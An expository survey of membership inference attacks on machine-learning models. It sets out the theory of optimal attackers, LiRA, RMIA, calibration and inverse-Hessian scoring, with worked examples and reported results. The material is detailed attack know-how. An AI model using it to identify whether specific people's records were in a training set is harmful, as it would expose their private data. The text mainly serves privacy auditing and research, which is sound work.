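Experiments can compare only attacks that somebody has built, so if a white-box attack barely beats a black-box one, the parameters may hold little extra information, or researchers may not have found a good way to use them. Two theoretical papers instead analyze a perfect attacker, and they reach opposite conclusions. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) concluded in *White-box vs Black-box* that such an attacker needs only the loss. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) concluded in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that against ordinarily trained models the attacker also needs the parameters. The papers disagree because they make different assumptions about how likely training is to produce any given model.

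### Training as a random draw

Two training runs on the same records usually give different models, because the order of the batches is random. A theorist can therefore describe training by the probability of ending with each possible set of parameters θ. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that

P(θ) ∝ exp(−(total loss of θ on the training records) / T)

The constant T, called the temperature, sets how random training is. It is unrelated to the output temperature that Shokri and colleagues tested as a defence. When T is close to zero, training almost always ends near the lowest total loss. Under this assumption, two models with the same total training loss are equally likely.

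Suppose for now that the attacker knows every training record other than the one under test. Let p(θ) be the probability that training on those records alone produces θ, and let ℓ(θ) be the loss of model θ on the record under test.

1. If the record was not in the training data, the probability of θ is p(θ).
2. If it was, its loss joins the total, which multiplies the weight of θ by e^(−ℓ(θ)/T). The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the probability of θ is p(θ) e^(−ℓ(θ)/T) / A, where A is the average of e^(−ℓ/T) over models trained without the record.
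3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives e^(−ℓ(θ)/T) / A. With τ defined as −T log A, this ratio equals e^((τ − ℓ(θ))/T).
4. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership are the prior odds times this ratio. If a share q of the tested records are members, then

P(member) = σ((τ − ℓ(θ))/T + log(q/(1 − q)))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns log-odds into a probability. The parameters drop out in step 3 because p(θ) appears in both cases and cancels, leaving only the loss on the record.

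τ is the record's typical loss under models that have not trained on it, computed as an average that gives more weight to lower losses. If half of those models had a loss of 1 on the record and half had a loss of 2, then with T = 0.5, τ would be 1.28 instead of the plain average of 1.5.

A real attacker doesn't know the other training records, so it has to average P(member) over the possible sets of them. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* makes explicit that this average should give more weight to the sets that fit the target model better. Under the same assumption, those weights also depend on the target model only through its losses on the other candidate records. A perfect attacker might therefore have to query the model about many records but would still not need its parameters.

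### Two records with the same loss

Suppose that T = 0.5, that half of the tested records are members, and that the target has a loss of 0.2 on each of two records:

| | Hard record | Easy record |
|---|---|---|
| Typical loss without training on it, τ | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Loss under the target | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (τ − loss) / T | 2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of membership | 0.88 | 0.52 |

A loss of 0.2 is strong evidence of membership for the hard record, because models that were not trained on it have a much higher loss. The same loss is almost no evidence for the easy record. If only 10% of the tested records were members, the probability of membership would fall to 0.45 for the hard record and 0.11 for the easy one.

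If τ is the same for every record, the probability of membership depends only on the loss, and the best rule is to flag every record whose loss is below a single cut-off, the kind of rule Yeom and colleagues had proposed. Song and Mittal's separate cut-offs for each class amount to assuming that τ is constant within a class. Sablayrolles and colleagues also suggest that the attack classifier of 2017 estimates τ without being designed to, and that its shadow models roughly average over possible training sets.

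They tested both versions on a small CIFAR-10 network like the one Shokri and colleagues had attacked. Using a single cut-off gave 77.1% accuracy. Estimating τ separately for each image, with 30 shadow models, raised this only to 77.6%. The estimates of τ were close together, so judging each image separately changed few decisions.

### What the 2019 theorem leaves open

The theorem compares two perfect attackers, but real attackers have to estimate τ because it is an average over every model that training might have produced. The parameters might help them estimate it.

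Besides the loss cut-offs, Sablayrolles and colleagues' 2019 paper includes an attack that uses the parameters. The attacker trains a comparison model on separate data, finds the direction in which training on the tested record would push that model, and checks whether the target model lies in that direction. On a simple classifier that tells trucks from boats, with 400 images of which half were members, this attack was 57.0% accurate, compared with 54.4% for a single loss cut-off and 52.1% for the correctness rule. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8%, 51.0% and 50.7%.

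These results are consistent with the theorem, because the single cut-off ignores differences in τ and is not the best possible use of the loss. The attack doesn't work on neural networks, because the hidden units of two models are usually misaligned.

### A limit from differential privacy

The general form of Bayes' rule in step 4 also gives a privacy guarantee. If training is ε-differentially private, the ratio in step 3 can be at most e^ε, so the log-odds can rise by at most ε. The sigmoid never rises faster than a quarter of the rise in its input, and therefore

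P(member) ≤ q + ε/4

With q = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, an attacker can be at most 52.5% sure that a record was a member. The bound by Yeom and colleagues gives a limit of about 55%, but it uses a different variant of the definition. At ε = 2 the new limit reaches 100% and so rules nothing out, although the sigmoid still caps the probability at 88%.

This bound holds for any distribution of parameters that training produces, not just the exponential one, even if the attacker has the parameters and every other training record. Sablayrolles and colleagues also use the exponential assumption to prove a weaker guarantee for attackers who don't know the other records. If, with probability 1 − δ, the target's loss on a record is no more than ε′ below the average loss of models trained without it, then P(member) is at most q + ε′/(4T) + δ.

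### How ordinary training departs from the assumption

The exponential formula describes certain training methods well, such as one that adds carefully chosen random noise at each step and shrinks the learning rate towards zero. But developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, taking a limited number of steps that stay large. Suri and colleagues argue that such training does not produce models with the probabilities that the theorem assumes.

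Their argument concerns the final stage of training, when the parameters jitter around a point θ* where the loss is lowest. The loss there has the shape of a bowl, which may be steep in some directions and shallow in others. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and moving away from the lowest point raises the loss by ½(100a² + b²):

| Model | a | b | Rise in loss | Squared distance from θ* |
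|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the exponential assumption, X and Y are equally likely because they have the same loss. But in stochastic gradient descent, the random error from using small batches is larger in steep directions, and so is the pull back towards the lowest point. These two effects roughly cancel, so the parameters spread about equally in all directions, and X is far more likely than Y.

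Suri and colleagues build on earlier mathematical work on gradient descent to calculate this spread. Leaving out regularisation and constants, their formula is

log P(θ) = −(c/η) ‖θ − θ*‖² + (c/(1 + μ)) L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, μ is the *momentum* (the share of each step that the training algorithm carries over into the next), L is the average training loss, and c is a positive number that depends on the batch size and the loss at θ*. The first term depends on distance, which the loss alone does not determine.

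### The score, term by term

Training without the tested record would settle around one point, θ₀, and training with it would settle around a slightly different one, θ₁. The perfect attacker mainly checks which of the two is closer to the target's parameters. Suppose θ₀ = (0, 0), θ₁ = (0.4, 0) and the target is at (0.3, 0.1). The target's squared distance is 0.10 from θ₀ and 0.02 from θ₁, which suggests membership.

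The attacker can't observe either point but can estimate both from the slope and curvature of the loss at the target's parameters. The curvature is a square table of numbers called the *Hessian*, H, with one row and one column for each parameter. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of H gives the distance and direction from the current parameters to the bottom of the bowl, with the sign reversed. The score uses two such products:

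- u = H⁻¹ × (average gradient of the other training records), which is the target's displacement from θ₀.
- v = H⁻¹ × (gradient of the tested record), which shows how strongly the record pulls on the parameters. Adding it to a training set of n records moves the resting point by about −v/n.

With α for the strength of L2 regularisation, and leaving out factors almost equal to 1, the score is

score = ℓ/(1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄)/η

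| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ/(1 + μ) | loss on the record, divided by one plus the momentum | How badly the target predicts the record |
| I₁ | ‖v‖²/n | How strongly the record pulls on the parameters |
| I₂ | 2 u·v | Whether that pull lines up with the target's displacement from θ₀ |
| I₃ | (α/n) v·H⁻¹v | A correction to I₁ for regularisation |
| I₄ | 2α u·H⁻¹v | A correction to I₂ for regularisation |

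The sum I₁ + I₂ is n times the difference between the two squared distances, so it is negative when the target is closer to θ₁. To get the probability of membership, the perfect attacker multiplies the score by a positive constant, adds the prior log-odds, applies the sigmoid and averages over the possible sets of other records.

On its own, the loss term raises this score as the loss increases, whereas in the 2019 formula a higher loss lowers the probability of membership. Suri and colleagues explain that the distance terms, which the score subtracts, tend to rise with the loss and outweigh the loss term. In their experiments the learning rate was 0.01 and the momentum 0.9, so the score multiplies the loss by about 0.5 and the distance terms by 100. A low loss should therefore still suggest membership, although they admit this part of the derivation is not rigorous.

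### What the 2024 theorem leaves open

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the final parameters, that training has run long enough to settle, and that removing one record hardly changes the shape of the bowl. Suri and colleagues expect the last assumption to hold unless the record is unusual. The derivation also assumes that each record's loss is close to the average. These last two assumptions may fail for unusual records with unusual losses, which are often the easiest for an attacker to identify. The formula also divides by the loss at the lowest point, so it breaks down for a network that fits its training data perfectly.

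The theorem shows that the loss on the tested record is not enough, but it doesn't rule out that an attacker could learn the rest from many queries. For example, an attacker can query a one-layer softmax model with the record of a shopper who bought nothing, then with records of shoppers who bought one product each. The attacker can compute all the weights from the resulting probabilities, up to a shift that doesn't affect any prediction, so black-box access to the probabilities of such a model is as good as white-box access.

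The theorem also doesn't give the size of the advantage. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the best white-box attack outperforms the best black-box one.

### The inverse-Hessian attack

Suri and colleagues turned their score into an attack by using the actual other training records instead of averaging over possible ones. They compared it with the likelihood-ratio attack, which used 127 shadow models for each target. The targets were small networks trained on purchase records and clothing images (FashionMNIST), and a one-layer model that separates odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST-Odd):

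| Data | Attack | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | Likelihood-ratio | 0.644 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Purchase-100 | Inverse-Hessian | 0.703 | 13.7% | 7.5% |
| MNIST-Odd | Likelihood-ratio | 0.568 | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| MNIST-Odd | Inverse-Hessian | 0.542 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| FashionMNIST | Likelihood-ratio | 0.578 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| FashionMNIST | Inverse-Hessian | 0.594 | 4.1% | 0.9% |

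The inverse-Hessian attack did much better on the purchase data and slightly better on the clothing images, but worse on the digits. The digit result is surprising under the theory, because Suri and colleagues chose that task, with a squared-error loss, as the most likely to satisfy their bowl-shape assumption.

On a smaller version of the purchase data, they removed terms from the score to see which ones mattered. The full score had an AUC of 0.791. Dropping both regularisation terms made no difference, and dropping the loss as well lowered the AUC only to 0.779. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the score detected 0.1% of members with the distance term I₁ alone, 0.7% with the distance term I₂ alone, and 16.7% with both.

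The attack is feasible only for small models. The Purchase-100 network had about 22,500 parameters, so its Hessian had about 500 million entries. For the DenseNet that Nasr and colleagues attacked, the Hessian would have about 655 trillion. An approximation that avoids storing the Hessian kept nearly all of the attack's accuracy but took 85 seconds per record, or about a day for 1,000 records.

The attacker also has to adjust the Hessian before inverting it, because the loss is almost flat in some directions. Suri and colleagues add a constant to the curvature in every direction, and the results depend heavily on that constant. On a four-layer network trained on purchase data, the constant that had worked elsewhere gave their attack an AUC of 0.691, against 0.843 for the likelihood-ratio attack. A larger constant raised their attack's AUC to 0.768. They don't know how to choose the constant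 before running the attack, and they picked the one for the main results by comparing AUCs, which requires knowing which records are members.

### Parameters or knowledge of the other records?

In this comparison, the inverse-Hessian attacker has not only the parameters but also every other training record. Those records are useful because the gradients of all the training records almost cancel out once training has settled. The gradients of the other records therefore sum to roughly the negative of the tested record's gradient if it was a member, and to roughly zero if it was not. An attacker with the parameters and all the other records can compute this sum.

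An attacker who lacks some of the records finds an additional remainder from the missing ones, which can easily hide the effect of a single record. Suri and colleagues measured this on the smaller purchase dataset:

| Share of the other training records known | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 13.5% | 4.2% |
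| 80% | 0.692 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 0.607 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

When the attacker was missing a tenth of the records, the attack found fewer than a quarter as many members at the strictest setting. With 80% of the records, it did worse than the likelihood-ratio attack, which had an AUC of 0.743 and found 9.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 20%, it was no better than guessing at low false-positive rates. Suri and colleagues therefore present it as a tool for developers to audit their own models, not as a practical attack.

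They tried to separate the two advantages with a *leave-one-out* control, which gives a black-box attacker the other records too. For each of 1,000 records, this attacker trains 100 models on all the other training records and uses their losses on the tested record to set a cut-off. They ran a second control that feeds the same kind of models into the likelihood-ratio attack:

| Attack | Has the parameters | Knows all the other records | AUC |
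|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-Hessian | yes | yes | 0.791 |
| Likelihood-ratio | no | no | 0.767 |
| Cut-off from leave-one-out models | no | yes | 0.737 |
| Likelihood-ratio with leave-one-out models | no | yes | 0.633 |

Suri and colleagues conclude that the attack's advantage comes mainly from the parameters, but their control is too weak to support that. Both black-box attackers who knew the other records did worse than the ordinary likelihood-ratio attacker, who didn't, so they must have used their knowledge badly. These two attackers trained models only without the tested record. An attacker who knows all the other records could also train models with it and compare the two groups, a stronger test that the experiment left out.

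The parameters alone didn't help much either, since the attack failed when the attacker lacked most of the other records. The experiment shows that the two advantages are powerful together, but not how much each contributes.

The inverse-Hessian attack picks out different records from the black-box attacks. At a false-positive rate of 30%, it found 64% of members and the likelihood-ratio attack found 65%, but they agreed on only 44% of members. Two independent attacks with those success rates would agree on about 54%. An auditor could therefore learn more by running both.

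### An independent test on fine-tuned models

Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, ran the attack on image classifiers that others had trained on a large photo collection. In the tests below, they replaced and trained only the last layer. This suits the theory, since a single softmax layer has no hidden units and its loss really is bowl-shaped. The figures are the median shares of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%:

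| Data | Training images per class | Likelihood-ratio | Inverse-Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 71% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 5% | 2% |
| PatchCamelyon (pathology images, two classes) | 256 | 10% | 3% |
| PatchCamelyon | 16,384 | 1% | 5% |

The likelihood-ratio attack did better in most settings, even though the inverse-Hessian attacker again knew every other training record. The inverse-Hessian attack did better only on PatchCamelyon with many images per class, where the likelihood-ratio attack was no better than guessing because one image among thousands hardly changes the model's confidence. Bai and colleagues attribute the inverse-Hessian attack's lead to its knowledge of the other records. The inverse-Hessian attack's results also varied widely across the ten repeats, with the middle half spanning 6 points.

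They recommend that auditors use both black-box and white-box attacks. The result is less useful to an outsider, because the inverse-Hessian attack did best only in a setting where the attacker has all but one of the tens of thousands of training images.

### Recent work that builds on the two theorems

The 2019 theorem still influences which attacks researchers study. Jebreel and colleagues restricted their 2026 review to black-box attacks partly because they consider these nearly as effective as white-box ones, citing the theorem. But the theorem doesn't prove this in general, since it covers only perfect attackers and models that follow the exponential formula. Their other reason, that real attackers usually lack the parameters, doesn't depend on the theorem.

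The formula has also led to better black-box attacks. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* estimates τ from the losses of a few shadow models, using the same calculation that gave 1.28 above, with T absorbed into the loss. Its attack, BASE, ranks records in the same order as one version of RMIA, the refinement of the likelihood-ratio attack, but needs far fewer queries.

The paper also extends the theorem to graph neural networks. Training on one item in a graph changes the model's predictions for the items linked to it, so the perfect attacker must include the changes in their losses. With four or eight shadow models, BASE and its graph version beat the likelihood-ratio attack on the four larger datasets. With 64 or 128 shadow models, the likelihood-ratio attack caught up on some datasets. All of these results keep the exponential assumption, so they don't show whether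 the parameters would help.

The parameters should help, even in theory, when an attacker sees a model before and after an update. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) starts from the fact that one step of gradient descent moves the parameters by the learning rate times the batch's average gradient. An attacker with both versions can therefore recover that average exactly and test whether the record's gradient is part of it.

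Suppose that a batch has 100 records and that, for one parameter, gradients have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tested record has a gradient of 5. Without the record, the batch average would be about 0, give or take 0.1. With it, the average would be about 0.05, with nearly the same spread. If the attacker finds an average of 0.08, the odds of membership rise by a factor of 1.3. This is weak evidence, but the attacker can combine it across the model's many parameters, as Homer and colleagues combined evidence across positions in the genome. The full formula also accounts for correlations between parameters and gives less weight to those whose gradients vary a lot.

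Assuming batch gradients follow a bell curve, Michel and colleagues prove that this is the best possible test, and that model versions from before or after the update add nothing. A single final model reveals much less, since the record's influence shrinks as training data accumulates.

They tested the attack as an auditing tool on a one-layer classifier of clothing images, trained with differential privacy at ε = 8. An auditor inserts a chosen record into one phase of training in some runs and leaves it out in others, then measures how often the attack can tell which runs included it. If the success rate is too high for a given ε, the true ε must be larger. With five released versions of the model, the attack on the parameters gave larger lower bounds on ε than attacks that compared only the losses before and after the same phase.

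The auditor knew in which phase the record might have been added, and chose that record from 1,000 candidates because its gradient was the most unusual, advantages that an outsider would lack. Recovery of the batch gradient is exact in the theory but was only approximate in the test, because the attack treated the hundreds of training steps in each phase as a single large step.

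## Can the attacks name members without many false alarms?

An attacker who tests many people will mostly be testing non-members, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more wrong accusations than right ones. Take the 2017 attack on Google's 100-class purchase model, with its precision of 0.935 and recall of 0.994 on equal numbers of members and non-members. Its false-positive rate of about 7% follows from those two figures:

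FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.994 × 0.065 / 0.935 ≈ 0.069

Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 shoppers, of whom 100 are members. The attack flags 99 of the members and 6.9% of the 9,900 non-members, which is about 684 people. Only 13% of the 783 flagged shoppers are members.

The same calculation works for any attack if the attacker thinks in odds:

odds that a flagged record is a member = (members ÷ non-members among the tested records) × (TPR ÷ FPR)

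In this example, the odds that a shopper is a member are 1 to 99 before the attack and about 14 to 99 after the attack flags them. For nine in ten flagged shoppers to be members, the true-positive rate would have to be about 890 times the false-positive rate. An attack that still found 99% of members would need a false-positive rate near 0.11%.

### High precision on a lopsided test

In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu showed how a test set can hide this problem. They attacked public CIFAR-100 classifiers from the collection that Nasr and colleagues had used, and told the attacker the membership of up to 80% of the images. Like much earlier work, their test followed the dataset's own split, with five members for every non-member:

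| Target | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.9% | 86.9% | 38.9% | 74.0% |
| ResNet | 87.3% | 87.9% | 64.5% | 61.7% |
| DenseNet | 87.0% | 98.3% | 65.0% | 66.7% |

The precision is less impressive than it looks, because calling every image a member would give 83%. When Rezaei and Liu tested the same ResNet attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision was 58%. With five non-members per member it was 21%, and with 99 non-members per member it would be about 1.4%.

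These attacks in large part detected whether the model had labelled the image correctly. Among correctly labelled images, the attack on ResNet had a balanced accuracy of 54% and flagged 84% of non-members as members. On two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, the attacks were barely better than guessing.

Rezaei and Liu also tried using the gradient, which they reduced to seven summary numbers such as its norm and its largest entry. On the correctly labelled DenseNet images, this raised balanced accuracy from 61% to 70% and cut the false-positive rate from 77% to 8%. The attack therefore found about 47% of members. But if one tested image in 100 were a member, fewer than 6% of the flagged images would be members.

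The drop from 77% to 8% exaggerates what the gradient adds, because the two attacks used very different cut-offs. The output-based attack flagged nearly every image, and a stricter cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms. DenseNet was also the exception, since the gradient attack still flagged 31% of non-members on AlexNet and 38% on ResNet. On ImageNet, its accuracy stayed within a few points of guessing.

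Rezaei and Liu could not find an attack with both high accuracy and few false alarms, so they concluded that a reliable attack was hard to achieve. But an attacker may not need to judge every record well. An attacker who names 50 patients with near certainty does serious harm, even if the attack fails on the other 9,950.

### Why balanced accuracy hides the difference

Carlini and colleagues argue for evaluating attacks at low false-positive rates by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

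Their real example is the loss cut-off, which they applied to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, using 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, but it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and did no better than guessing at any rate below 20%.

This happens because a good classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1 on easy images, such as some frogs, whether or not it trained on them, so the lowest losses belong to members and non-members alike. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, while the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. A loss cut-off is therefore good at showing that a record was *not* in the training data, and balanced accuracy counts that as much as identifying members.

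The 2017 attack fared little better when Carlini and colleagues re-ran it with 256 shadow models. Guessing would find 0.1% of members at the false-positive rate in this table:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: members found at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss cut-off (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
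| Attack classifiers of 2017 | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Cut-offs for each class (Song and Mittal) | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |

If one tested image in 100 were a member, about 3% of the CIFAR-10 images that the 2017 attack flagged would be members. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it found no members on either dataset. The shadow models shared some training data with the target models, which favoured the attack, but the targets overfitted less than many of those in the original paper. The published precision and recall for Google's purchase model describe only one cut-off, so we can't calculate how the attack would have done there at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

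### Difficulty calibration

All three attacks in the table judge a record against a standard that it shares with many others. An attack that tolerates few false alarms has to tell an easy non-member from a hard member, and a shared cut-off can't do that. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed a simple correction:

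calibrated score = score under the target − average score under reference models

The score can be the negative loss, the negative gradient norm or any other measure that tends to be higher for members. The reference models are shadow models trained on other data from the same population. Suppose an easy photo has a loss of 0.02 under the target model and 0.03 under the reference models, while a hard photo has losses of 0.5 and 2.0. The plain loss makes the easy photo look more like a member. Calibration subtracts the target loss from the reference loss, which gives 0.01 for the easy photo and 1.5 for the hard one, so the hard photo now looks more like a member.

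This is the typical loss τ of the 2019 theory turned into a general recipe. Watson and colleagues mostly used a single reference model:

| Data | Score | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Loss | 0.676 | 0.731 | 71.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient norm | 0.678 | 0.787 | 71.9% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Loss | 0.911 | 0.903 | 91.1% | 82.9% |
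| CIFAR-100 | Gradient norm | 0.912 | 0.924 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet | Loss | 0.547 | 0.557 | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet | Gradient norm | 0.540 | 0.511 | 53.8% | 51.8% |

Calibration lowered the accuracy of the loss score by 8 points on CIFAR-100 and hurt the gradient-norm score on ImageNet, so the paper's summary, that calibration reduces false alarms without a loss in accuracy, is too generous. The benefit is that the highest-scoring records were mostly members after calibration, which hardly affects accuracy. Carlini and colleagues later found the same tradeoff. Calibrating the loss with shadow models that had not trained on the record left balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 59.1%, but the attack found 1.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

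An attacker who has the target's parameters can get a reference model with less computation by continuing to train the target on other records, as Watson and colleagues did. A network trained on new data tends to forget its old members, especially unusual ones, so the retrained copy can stand in for a model that was never trained on them. On CIFAR-10 this gave AUCs of 0.708 for the loss and 0.762 for the gradient norm, somewhat below those from a fresh reference model.

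### The likelihood-ratio attack, step by step

Calibration compares a record's score with an average, but an average does not show how far scores usually stray from it. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, estimates that spread as well. To test a record x with true label y, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train N shadow models on random samples of the population, arranged so that half of them train on x and half do not.
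2. Query each shadow model with x and read off p, the probability of the true label. Convert it to log-odds, φ = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Compute the mean and variance of φ over the models that trained on x, and fit a bell curve (a Gaussian) to them. Do the same for the models that did not.
4. Query the target with x and compute its φ.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve. This is the likelihood ratio Λ.
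6. Call x a member if Λ exceeds a cut-off, which the attacker sets according to how many false alarms are tolerable.

The conversion in step 2 matters because a bell curve fits the log-odds well, but not the probabilities, which pile up near 0 and 1, or the losses, which are heavily skewed.

Here is one record with invented numbers. Among shadow models that trained on it, φ has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so they typically give its true label a probability of about 0.98. Among the others the mean is 1, a probability of about 0.73, and the standard deviation is also 1. The target gives the true label 0.98:

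- φ = log(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89
- height of the "in" curve at 3.89: 0.397
- height of the "out" curve at 3.89: 0.0061
- Λ = 0.397 / 0.0061 ≈ 65

The target model is 65 times more likely to give this answer if it trained on the record. If half the tested records were members, the record would have about a 98% chance of being a member. If only one in 100 were, the chance would be about 40% (odds of 65 to 99).

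If the "out" models varied more on this record, with a standard deviation of 2 and the same mean, Λ would drop to 5.7, because a model not trained on the record would then reach 0.98 fairly often. Difficulty calibration, which subtracts an average, would give the same score in both cases.

LiRA uses shadow models to fit two curves for each record, whereas the 2017 attack used them to supply examples for a general classifier. Fitting a record's curves takes many models, but the attacker can reuse one set of 256 for every record in a pool.

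Carlini and colleagues measured what each ingredient adds on CIFAR-10, starting from the plain loss cut-off:

| Version of the attack | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| One loss cut-off for all records | 0.0% |
| A cut-off for each record, from shadow models | 1.7% |
| Log-odds in place of the loss | 1.9% |
| Bell curves and the likelihood ratio | 5.6% |
| Queries with mirrored and shifted copies of the image | 8.4% |

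The last step works because developers often train on such copies too. On CIFAR-100, the full attack found 27.6% of members, while the 2017 attack found 1.6% on the same models.

Even with these figures, some accusations would be wrong. If one in 100 of the images tested were a member, about 46% of those flagged on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be members, and 74% on CIFAR-100. At a stricter rate of 0.001%, LiRA still found 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members, and about 96% of the flagged images would be members. This assumes the attacker can set the cut-off that precisely, which is hard without the target's training data.

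LiRA is weaker on the purchase data. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found that it identified 4.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.8% when the target model was trained with stronger measures against overfitting. If one shopper in 100 were a member, 31% and 8% of the flagged shoppers, respectively, would be members. The comparison with the opening example is loose because their target models were right on 93% to 95% of new shoppers, while the 2017 Google model was right on only 66%.

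Some records are far more exposed than average. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the CIFAR-10 training data and measured the distance between the "in" and "out" curves for each one. Images with random wrong labels were the easiest to detect, because a model rarely gives a wrong label high confidence unless it has trained on that example. Photographs from another collection were also easier to detect than ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A patient with a rare combination of conditions is probably also more exposed than a typical one.

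The train-test gap is a poor guide to how well an attack can identify members with few false alarms. Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps where one was 100 times as vulnerable as another, measured by the share of members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

### What it costs, and cheaper versions

One of the CIFAR classifiers took six minutes to train, so training 256 of them takes about 26 hours on one machine. Training more models helps less after 64. With fewer than 64, estimating one spread for all records works better than estimating a separate one for each.

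The attack as described also requires knowing which records to test before training the shadow models, because the attacker has to train on x. An *offline* version avoids this by using only models not trained on the record and estimating how often such a model would be at least as confident as the target. For the record above, the estimate is 0.19%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version found 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members, compared with 8.4% for the full attack.

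For large models even dozens of training runs are out of reach, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still names retraining as the main obstacle to routine auditing with such attacks. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack, RMIA, that can work with one or two reference models. It compares the tested record with random records from the population:

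1. Divide the target's probability for the record's true label by the average probability from the reference models. If these are 0.98 and 0.70, the ratio is 1.4.
2. Compute the same ratio for many random records from the population.
3. Use the share of those records with a lower ratio as the score. If 1.4 beats 990 out of 1,000, the score is 0.99.

A random non-member is another draw from the population, so it should score above 0.99 about 1% of the time. The attacker can therefore choose a false-positive rate directly. They can also require the record to beat the others by some margin.

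RMIA has a clear advantage when the attacker has few reference models. With one or two, it found two to four times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues cite later comparisons in which LiRA is stronger once the attacker has more than 128 shadow models, which contradicts Zarifzadeh and colleagues' claim that RMIA is better than LiRA with any number of models.

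An approach from 2026 drops the extra models altogether but answers a narrower question. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate how much a model's loss on a training record would rise if the developer had left that record out. For linear regression the estimate is

rise in loss ≈ 2 × (error on the record)² × leverage

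*Leverage* measures how unusual a record's features are compared with the rest of the training data. A record that is both unusual and badly predicted influences the model most. For a deep network, they apply the classification version of this formula to the linear last layer, using the features the earlier layers produce.

They checked the estimates against LiRA with 200 shadow models. The table shows how many of the 1% of members most exposed to LiRA appeared in the top 5% of each cheap ranking, where a random ranking would catch 5%:

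| Target | Ranking by loss | Ranking by gradient norm | Ranking by estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 54% | 37% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 24% | 12% | 37% |
| Blood-cell images, last layer only | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| Film reviews, last layer of a language model | 11% | 7% | 8% |

Computing the estimates takes between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the time needed to train the 200 models. They are useful to a developer who wants to know which patients a release would expose most. They do not reveal to an outsider who was in the data, because every record ranked in this experiment was a member. The ranking also missed many exposed records, including nearly two-thirds of them on CIFAR-100.

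### Putting a limit on wrong accusations

An attacker who tests a thousand records, nearly all of them non-members, with a 1% false positive rate should expect about ten false alarms. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of non-members among the flagged records. Its method uses an existing attack to score the tested records and a set of known non-members. For each tested record, it finds the share of known non-members that look at least as much like members. It then corrects these shares, because all the tests rely on the same known non-members, and flags the records whose corrected share falls below a chosen level.

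The standard correction of this kind is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep the false discovery rate at 5% over 1,000 tests, it requires the k-th most suspicious record to have a share below 5% × k / 1,000. A record that stands out alone needs a share below 0.005%, so the attacker needs about 20,000 known non-members to compare it with. If 100 records stand out together, a share below 0.5% is enough for each.

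The guarantee holds only if the known non-members come from the same population as the tested ones. It also doesn't strengthen the attack, so when the evidence is weak, the procedure flags nobody.

### Shadow models for language models

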